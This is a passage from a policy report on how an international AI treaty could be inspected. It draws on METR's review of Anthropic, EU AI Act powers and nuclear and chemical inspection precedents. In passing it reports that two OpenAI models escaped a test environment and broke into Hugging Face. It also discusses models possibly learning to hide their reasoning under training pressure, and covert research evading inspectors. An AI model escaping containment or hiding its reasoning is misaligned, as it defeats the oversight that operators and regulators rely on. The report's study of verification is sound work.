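The last column is the most worrying for inspectors. The MIRI draft does not require approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, and sixteen unmonitored H100s can complete a run of about that size in a week. On the historical trend, such a cluster would reach the level that the draft now bans in about four years, and at the faster rates in less than two.

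Those faster rates are extrapolations from one company's results on tasks with clear right answers. They also assume that researchers keep the computing they use for experiments, much of which a treaty would take away. Cotra's simple model treats researchers' labour and experimental computing as equally important, so cutting the computing to a quarter while labour stays the same halves the pace of discovery. Limits on chips would therefore slow research too, and the true rate under a treaty would probably be below the table's bottom rows.

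However, AI now supplies some of the research labour. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI must be multiplying research labour at Anthropic about tenfold to sustain the current pace. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, and chips running a permitted model look much the same whether the model is helping a customer or working on a forbidden training method. An inspector who checks only which model is running would therefore not detect the forbidden research.

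Scher and colleagues accept that the limits will loosen. They expect models trained at their threshold to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. They propose letting the parties change the thresholds later and restricting the research itself.

### Monitoring the researchers

Article IX of the MIRI draft sets out how inspectors would check the research ban. Each party would create or empower a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them what they may not study and penalise those who study it anyway. The agency would also run a secure channel for scientists to report forbidden discoveries they had made by accident, so that it could contain the information.

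International staff would then check on the researchers directly. They could interview people who once did restricted research or now work close to it, and monitor where those people are and who employs them. They could also place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to tell apart from forbidden ones. Their reports would go to the Executive Council, with as much sensitive material as possible kept confidential.

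Monitoring people is more practical if there are few of them. In 2025 David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of compute to develop a frontier model. A government could hardly move dozens of them into a secret project unnoticed. But many more people could contribute a useful algorithm, and AI assistance will presumably increase that number.

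Article IX also relies on the domestic agency, which belongs to the government that might be cheating. The agency could deter a professor from working on a banned method, but would be little use against a secret programme run by its own government. The embedded auditors look like the strongest part of the scheme, because they would see the work itself and not just hear about it in interviews. Researchers need the list of forbidden topics to obey the ban, but a covert project could also use it to see which directions look most promising.

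### Publishing the research

Plan A takes the opposite approach. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project names "total research transparency" as one of the plan's founding principles, replacing today's system, in which companies hoard their secrets to compete. As Cotra describes it, anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Developers would still protect customer data and model weights, even from their own researchers.

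Cotra likes the idea because of her experience with the alternative. At METR, she helped run an assessment of several AI companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, which left little room to find problems they hadn't anticipated. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss them. A friend compared the process to a security audit in which the auditor can't see the building's plans but can ask whether anyone knows of an unlocked door.

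Under full publication, outsiders could look for violations themselves. They would include researchers at rival companies, who know enough to spot a violation and have a reason to report it. This may be the best solution yet proposed to the shortage of qualified inspectors.

Publication would expose companies' secrets and take away much of the United States' lead. It would also give every new method to covert projects and countries outside the deal. A covert project might have only a few chips, but the world's best algorithms would help it get more out of them. The MIRI draft would limit the spread of a dangerous discovery, whereas Plan A would publish it and rely on the parties to agree quickly on a ban. Publication therefore seems safer while the parties control nearly all the chips, and riskier as better methods reduce the number of chips a project needs.

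In a milder version, companies would publish the trends but not the methods. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier companies publish information about how far they have automated their own research. That would help governments decide when to tighten a limit, but it wouldn't show whether anyone is breaking it.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

One option between full publication and monitoring individuals is to let outside evaluators examine confidential evidence and report their conclusions. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, is an unusually deep example. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the company provided, which included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing used for each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models,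 and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of AI models for the project. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

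Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The data on unreleased models don't fit that explanation, and including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An inspectorate that saw only released products would have missed this evidence.

METR concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions also covered key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. Those estimates are close to what treaty members would need to decide how quickly to lower a compute limit. At least one company has them, but outsiders cannot see them.

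According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument suits Anthropic's interests, but it has some merit because publishing such details could undermine efforts to slow the race.

### What a right would add

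METR had already seen the information that was redacted from what it published. Treaty inspectors could have the same access and report in full to the member governments but not to the public. But those governments would include the rivals from whom the company most wants to keep its methods. A treaty would therefore need separate rules for what inspectors may see and for what they may pass on, and to whom.

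METR's work was also limited because its access was voluntary. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Bot Mutiny, a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety was under way when the company dropped it, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Inspectors with a legal right to inspect could have insisted on the check, and would not need the company to invite them back.

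A right to inspect would also let inspectors compare a company's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

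In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, although METR agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. This error looks more like carelessness than deceit, but a treaty that relied on written declarations would be vulnerable to both.

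However, a right of access cannot force a company to be candid. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. The company let METR talk to people who could explain the numbers. A hostile laboratory could hand over every file the treaty required and explain nothing. Inspectors may therefore learn more from voluntary access to a cooperative company than from compulsory access to an uncooperative one, but the company they most need to examine may refuse to grant voluntary access.

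### The powers that already exist

The European Commission has the closest existing legal right to examine frontier models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the main provisions:

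- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures.
- Article 101 lets it fine the provider.

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including cybersecurity and loss of human control.

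The Commission's AI Office began using these powers quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Requesting information is much less intrusive than examining a model, so these requests do not show whether the Office could evaluate a model against its provider's wishes.

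These powers show that a foreign authority can claim a right to examine American models without a treaty with the United States. But a company can avoid inspection by not selling in Europe. The Act also does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so the Commission could not use these rules to inspect a Chinese or American defence laboratory, however large its training runs.

Inspectors may also have the right to ask for information without knowing what to ask for. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may prove as useful as its formal powers.

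Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress use its subpoena power to obtain Anthropic's full evidence. A subpoena could reveal what METR had to leave out, but it would inform American legislators once and would not give other countries continuing assurance.

### Who could judge the evidence?

An inspector who gains access still has to understand the evidence, and AI companies can pay people with the necessary skills far more than a public body can. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If every assessment needed as many people as METR's did, a unit that size could run about fourteen at once, so staff numbers are not the main obstacle. Keeping good people may be harder. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR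 disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

The compute limits in the MIRI draft partly address this problem, because an inspector can count operations without deciding whether the resulting model is dangerous. They don't help with Article IX, which requires someone to decide whether a particular experiment counts as forbidden research. A treaty that halted frontier development would put many qualified people out of work, and the inspectorate could hire some of them. The International Science and Technology Center did something similar after the Cold War, when it gave former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

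### Rules that go out of date

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it is to write a rule about the pace of research. Cotra explains that one of its thresholds applies when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to progress, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said the speedup was below a factor of two. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's later estimates were above or below two, depending on the analysis. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra judged that it already had. Those involved gave different answers even though they were broadly cooperative, and rival governments would probably find it even harder to agree.

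Forecasts are just as unstable. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier after reading METR's assessment. They now think AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Several of them belong to the AI Futures Project, which had published Plan A only four months earlier.

Scher and colleagues respond by setting low initial limits that the parties can adjust. Under Plan A, a rule could remain vague because everyone could see what companies were doing. Cotra gives the example of several AI companies' promise not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because such pressure might teach the models to hide what they are thinking. "Too much" is hard to define in advance, but outside experts watching the training might recognise it.

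Both responses still require governments to agree after seeing the evidence. A treaty could make agreement easier by lowering the compute limit by an agreed factor each year unless the parties voted to keep it. A deadlock would then tighten the rules instead of loosening them. Negotiators would need a credible estimate of algorithmic progress to choose the factor, which is another reason to give inspectors access to the figures Anthropic redacted.

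### The objection from scientific freedom

Article IX would let an international body track the whereabouts of people whose past research was legal when they did it. The tracking could last for decades and would also affect people who work in neighbouring fields. Scientists who accidentally discovered a more efficient training method would have to report it and keep it secret. Some advocates of a ban have suggested exploring whether deliberately trying to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity.

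Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions are "narrowly targeted" at research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement. They admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course is riskier. That comparison depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, so it will not persuade a scientist who doubts the danger. The word "narrowly" also seems optimistic, since Scher and colleagues say the restrictions may eventually expand. Governments that already watch their scientists closely would find Article IX easier to apply, and might welcome an international reason to do so.

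A narrower version could limit interviews and tracking to people who have worked with monitored clusters. If computing power for experiments matters as much as Cotra's model assumes, those are the people most able to turn an idea into a dangerous model. Inspectors would leave most university researchers alone, but they would miss discoveries that need only a few chips. Each improvement in algorithms would make that gap more serious.

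## How well have existing inspection regimes worked?

In 1946, a few months after Hiroshima, governments first asked whether inspectors could keep up with a fast-moving technology. The Truman administration needed a plan for the United Nations to stop the spread of atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the work, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of the ideas. They concluded unanimously in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a ban policed only by inspectors offered "no prospect of security".

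### The plan of 1946

Making fuel for a power station involves most of the same steps as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and work out what each plant was for. They would need to know as much as the engineers they were watching and keep up with what those engineers invented. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to keep track of where scientists worked, and probably students too, much as Article IX of the MIRI draft would require for AI. Acheson and Lilienthal's group doubted that good people would want the job, because it gave them "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

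The group worried more about rivalry between countries than about any technical problem. If every country ran its own uranium plants, each would suspect the others of planning a bomb, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret project of its own.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international body take over the dangerous work and leave countries the safe uses of atomic energy. Inspectors would then have a much simpler job, because anyone else doing the dangerous work would be breaking the rules, whatever their intentions. The report also said that any such plan had to give warning of a breach early enough for other countries to act, and that no country should be much less secure than the rest if the plan collapsed. The reasoning behind a shared AI project is much the same.

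Truman gave the plan to the financier Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, wanted to destroy existing weapons first, settle inspection later and keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The talks continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

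Each side had asked the other to take the first risk. An AI agreement that sent inspectors everywhere at once but let the leading country keep its best models would invite the same objection from the country that was behind.

### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a more modest task. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, seal it and film it to check that nobody diverts any to a bomb. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. That averages just over two per facility, a long way from 300 inspectors per plant, and cameras and seals do much of the work that the planners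 of 1946 expected people to do.

The method works well for material that a country has declared. Its weakness became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site where they had regularly visited only the buildings that Iraq declared. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that more than 140 countries have since brought into force. Countries that accept it tell the agency about related research, manufacturing and mining as well as nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium.

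The agency can also request a special inspection of an undeclared place if it thinks a country's information is inadequate. The host has to agree, but the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent. If the host still refuses, the agency can't force its way in, but the Board can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council.

### Chemical plants and managed access

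The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest inspection rights of any global treaty. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects declared sites, including many privately owned chemical plants. It oversaw the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, which was completed in 2023.

A challenge inspection can take place anywhere on the suspected country's territory, and that country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. The host country gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It can then negotiate over where they may go, but must let them inside the disputed area within 108 hours of their arrival.

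During those hours the host can prepare for managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all, and to test only for whether a banned substance is present. If it hides something this way, it has to make a reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means. Routine visits already use some of these methods. The OPCW's portable analysers can be set to report only matches with a list of relevant chemicals, so a company doesn't have to reveal what else is in its tanks. The sealed computers that engineers propose for data centres would limit what they report in the same way.

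Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have practised challenge inspections many times, but none requested a real one in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that members tend not to request one when the suspected country has a powerful protector. Syria was an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile under supervision, but OPCW investigators later blamed its air force for several chemical attacks. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was about the most they could do on their own.

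The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five countries hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped to launch the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. American AI companies could make much the same argument against inspections.

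### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

The United States and the Soviet Union went further than any other rivals have in letting each other carry out inspections. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In his official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan (1993) notes that the United States had sought on-site inspection for more than thirty years. An agreement on military exercises had introduced it on a small scale in 1987, when the 35 countries involved carried out a total of five inspections. The INF Treaty entitled the two superpowers to more than 340 in its first full year.

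Under the INF Treaty, ten-person American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union and its allies, while Soviet teams could visit 31 American sites. Escorts stayed with the visitors throughout. After the first round of visits, Article XI of the *INF Treaty Text* (1987) allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year, falling to ten in the final years. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains that the host had nine hours to bring a team to the site the team had named. One hour after learning which site it was, the host could no longer remove any missiles.

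The two sides also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. Six times a year, the Americans could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs at a base for longer-range missiles and leave the missiles in view. A joint commission handled disputes but could not impose penalties. If talks failed, the injured side could only respond in kind or withdraw from the agreement.

At two factories, inspectors watched the gates day and night. Andersson Sundén and colleagues open their study with one of them, a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, where they say thirty Americans lived beside the plant for thirteen years and checked every truck for the banned SS-20 missile. The treaty specifies the same place and duration, but thirty was the maximum number of inspectors. The study leaves out what made the job difficult. Votkinsk was by then assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the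 treaty allowed, and its first stage looked like that of the SS-20, so the inspectors had to make sure that missiles leaving the plant as SS-25s were not SS-20s.

The Soviet inspectors in Utah had a different task, watching a plant that had once made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The treaty named the plant because the United States had no factory assembling a legal missile that looked like a banned one.

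The Americans planned to use a machine called CargoScan to X-ray the railcars that carried missiles out of Votkinsk. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes how this led to a crisis in March 1990, when the two sides disagreed about whether the machine was ready and a missile left the plant anyway. They settled the dispute by agreeing on new procedures, and the monitoring then went on much as the negotiators had intended. The parties to an AI agreement should expect similar trouble with network taps, and would need a rule for what happens to the host's work while the inspectors' equipment is out of order.

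Judged by its own aims, the INF Treaty's inspection regime worked very well. Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles. Early estimates put the American share at up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year, which even after inflation is far less than the $3 billion that 100,000 H100 chips would cost. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, long before the dispute over a new Russian missile that ended the treaty.

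The START treaties applied the same approach to intercontinental weapons. Under New START, signed in 2010, each side could make 18 visits a year. Inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted its warheads, which the host had covered beforehand. If the host said another object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a neutron detector. They learned how many warheads there were but almost nothing about their design. This is probably the best example of managed access between rivals, but either side could easily stop cooperating. Visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, while the treaty was still in force.

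### A test ban with sensors but no visits

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 relies mainly on a worldwide network of 337 facilities that pick up shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles. The treaty has never entered into force because nine countries, including the United States, have not ratified it, but the network operates anyway. Kimball (2026), in *The CTBT at 30*, calls the network more effective than the negotiators expected. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, the half-built network detected it, although the explosion was well under a kiloton.

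Inspectors may not visit a suspected test site until the nuclear test-ban treaty takes effect. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association and opposes a return to testing, points out that the seismic data are inconclusive. A visit might have settled the question. The accusation has become part of the American argument for resuming tests. Kimball suggests that, without waiting for the treaty, the nuclear powers let each other place neutron detectors at their experimental sites or accept extra sensors nearby.

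An AI agreement that relied only on satellites and power meters could get stuck in the same way.

| Regime | Who inspects | What they may do | What happens if a state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Agency staff | Check declared material; visit more places under the Additional Protocol; request special inspections | The Board can report the state to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW staff | Visit declared sites routinely; go anywhere after a challenge | Members can suspend the state's rights and turn to the United Nations |
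| INF Treaty and START | The other party | Make a fixed number of visits; live beside certain factories | A joint commission discusses it; the other party can respond in kind or leave |
| Test-ban treaty | A sensor network | Listen and sample from a distance; visit only once the treaty is in force | No right of access exists yet |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | Nothing | A party can complain to the Security Council |

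### What the Uppsala study found

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns across all such treaties, using data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. They sorted inspectors into three types: those sent by another party, those working for a body the treaty created, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95 per cent of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to practicality, because two countries can easily inspect each other but a hundred cannot. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as political. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones. All ten clauses protecting satellites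 and other national technical means from interference, and all seven bans on concealment, were in bilateral treaties.

These figures describe what negotiators wrote down, not how well it worked. The study counts a right that nobody has ever used the same as one that inspectors used every week. It still helps show who should inspect, and concludes that a global AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. But most AI proposals begin with the United States and China, whose history suggests that they should inspect each other. The MIRI draft provides for both, which fits the record better than either would alone.

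The researchers think AI will be harder to inspect than weapons for three reasons, all of which had worried the planners of 1946. First, chips have both civilian and military uses. Second, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits their service to seven years. Third, AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so the rules would need constant revision, whereas the chemical convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work.

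Their proposed organisation would have three layers:

- A global network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus whatever companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites after an anomaly or a request.
- Certain anomalies in computing would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation.

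The automatic trigger is the most original idea, and it addresses a failure of the chemical convention. However, a powerful country could still bargain over the threshold when it is set, and rough power measurements would cause false alarms. The trigger would send inspectors to the site without a political fight, but the host would still decide whether to let them in.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

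The IAEA has formally demanded a special inspection against a country's wishes only once, in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea let inspectors in and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples by wiping surfaces at its Yongbyon laboratory. Part of any plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the proportion of americium shows when someone last purified the plutonium. The samples suggested that North Korea had purified separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. It had apparently made more plutonium than it admitted, although nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

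Examining the waste would probably have answered the question. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. Workers had buried one of them and landscaped the ground above it. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to nuclear work. The IAEA's Board gave it a month to comply. Instead, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a step it suspended in June.

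On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, by thirteen votes to none with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no penalty. A year later North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence about its past. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze the reactor in return for oil and two new power stations. Inspectors could watch the freeze, but the visit to the waste sites had to wait until builders had finished much of the first power station, which never happened. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

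The inspectors did very well. Within months of arriving, they caught a secretive government in a false statement about events before their arrival. But the case also shows how a government can trade away inspectors' access. The United States cared more about stopping future plutonium production than about learning what had happened in the past, and it may have been right, since the freeze held for eight years.

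### How the IAEA lost sight of Iran's uranium

Iran's secret enrichment work came to light in 2002. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council in 2006, and China and Russia supported sanctions. A 2015 deal lifted the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and unusually close inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran cut back the inspectors' access in 2021.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the attacks. Iran had just told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. They still don't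 know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

They also don't know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, has said this could be enough for ten bombs. Under its own guidelines, the agency should check such material every month.

In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. After a second war began on 28 February 2026, the IAEA (2026) stopped all its work on the ground and withdrew its inspectors. Its only inspection between then and mid-November was a routine one at the Bushehr power station in early June.

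The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any sanctions. The 2006 referral led to several rounds of sanctions.

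Iran claims a right to suspend inspections, not to refuse them. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and that treaty law allows a country to suspend a duty it cannot perform. He also noted that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that no circumstances permit a suspension and that the agency sees no technical or safety obstacle to its inspectors returning. Neither side had changed its position by 19 November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the four powers accused Iran of "stonewalling". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections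 amid continued military threats* (2026) quoted Najafi's complaint that they were blaming the victim.

Iran's argument is convincing for the weeks when it was being bombed. It is less convincing as a reason for withholding a written account of its uranium, which Iran could have sent the agency without letting anyone near a damaged building. But such an account would help an attacker choose targets. Iran has complained to the agency about leaks, and about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government that expects an attack has good reason to hide the information inspectors need. The MIRI draft would face this problem from the start, since each party would have to report the location of its chips, and a country that broke the rules could be attacked.

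### What carries over to AI

Like enrichment plants, data centres are large, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, so inspectors should be able to monitor declared data centres at least as well as the IAEA monitors declared nuclear sites.

The main difference between nuclear and AI inspections is that nuclear violations leave more lasting evidence. Inspectors could tell from North Korea's plutonium when it had been purified, and North Korea could not remove all the traces. A chip keeps no trace of last month's work once it starts on something else. If inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the last count, but if they missed a month at a data centre, they could not reconstruct what its chips had done. In that month, a site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed could complete about 130 training runs at the MIRI draft's upper limit.

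Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections would be too slow. Its rules can allow five days between the first warning and access to the building, which is enough time for about twenty such runs at the same site. Short-notice visits would still be useful for finding undeclared chips, which are harder to move than files. The permanent monitoring at Votkinsk is a better model for checking what declared chips do.

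The inspectors at Votkinsk could rely on physical differences between a legal missile and a banned one, but the same chips in the same racks can train a medical model or a forbidden one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast this with sarin, which has no civilian use. The problem is not new, though, because the OPCW also inspects plants that handle ordinary industrial chemicals, including one used to make both ink and mustard gas. Its inspectors don't have to judge anyone's intentions because the treaty lists particular substances and quantities.

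Negotiators could try to do the same for AI by basing rules on something measurable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another country can check. Another country could check compliance with a limit on FLOP, for example, but not with a ban on "dangerous research".

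## How do states leave treaties?

States usually leave a treaty by invoking its withdrawal clause, giving notice and waiting out the notice period. General treaty law covers whatever the clause leaves out. In 1993, for example, North Korea responded to the IAEA's demand for a special inspection by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty gave it the right to leave, on conditions that negotiators had settled in 1968.

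### The law of leaving

The general rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. A state that ignores the treaty's conditions for leaving is still a party, and it breaks the treaty if it stops complying.

If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. This wording was a compromise. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that the lawyers who prepared the convention disagreed about whether to presume a right to withdraw. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that states could leave trade agreements and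 alliances but not peace settlements or disarmament treaties. An agreement to limit AI looks more like a disarmament treaty, so a government that wants to be able to leave should seek an explicit exit clause.

In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, while the Secretary-General thought North Korea would need the consent of all the other parties. North Korea apparently gave way, and in 2000 it sent the committee an overdue report.

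A party can also try to leave by arguing that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes this difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. Hungary used this argument to justify abandoning a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing the fall of communism and new environmental knowledge, among other things. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because the treaty had allowed for new knowledge.

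*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 might apply if a country outside an AI agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That seems doubtful, because negotiators would foresee the possibility.

Under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally has to leave the whole treaty or none of it, so it can't use withdrawal to get rid of the inspectors while holding the other parties to their limits.

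Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but keeps any obligations that arose while it was a party and remains responsible for earlier breaches. For example, after Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s, the regional human rights commission could still hear complaints about what the country had done before its exit took effect. A departing state also remains bound by duties that exist independently of the treaty under customary international law.

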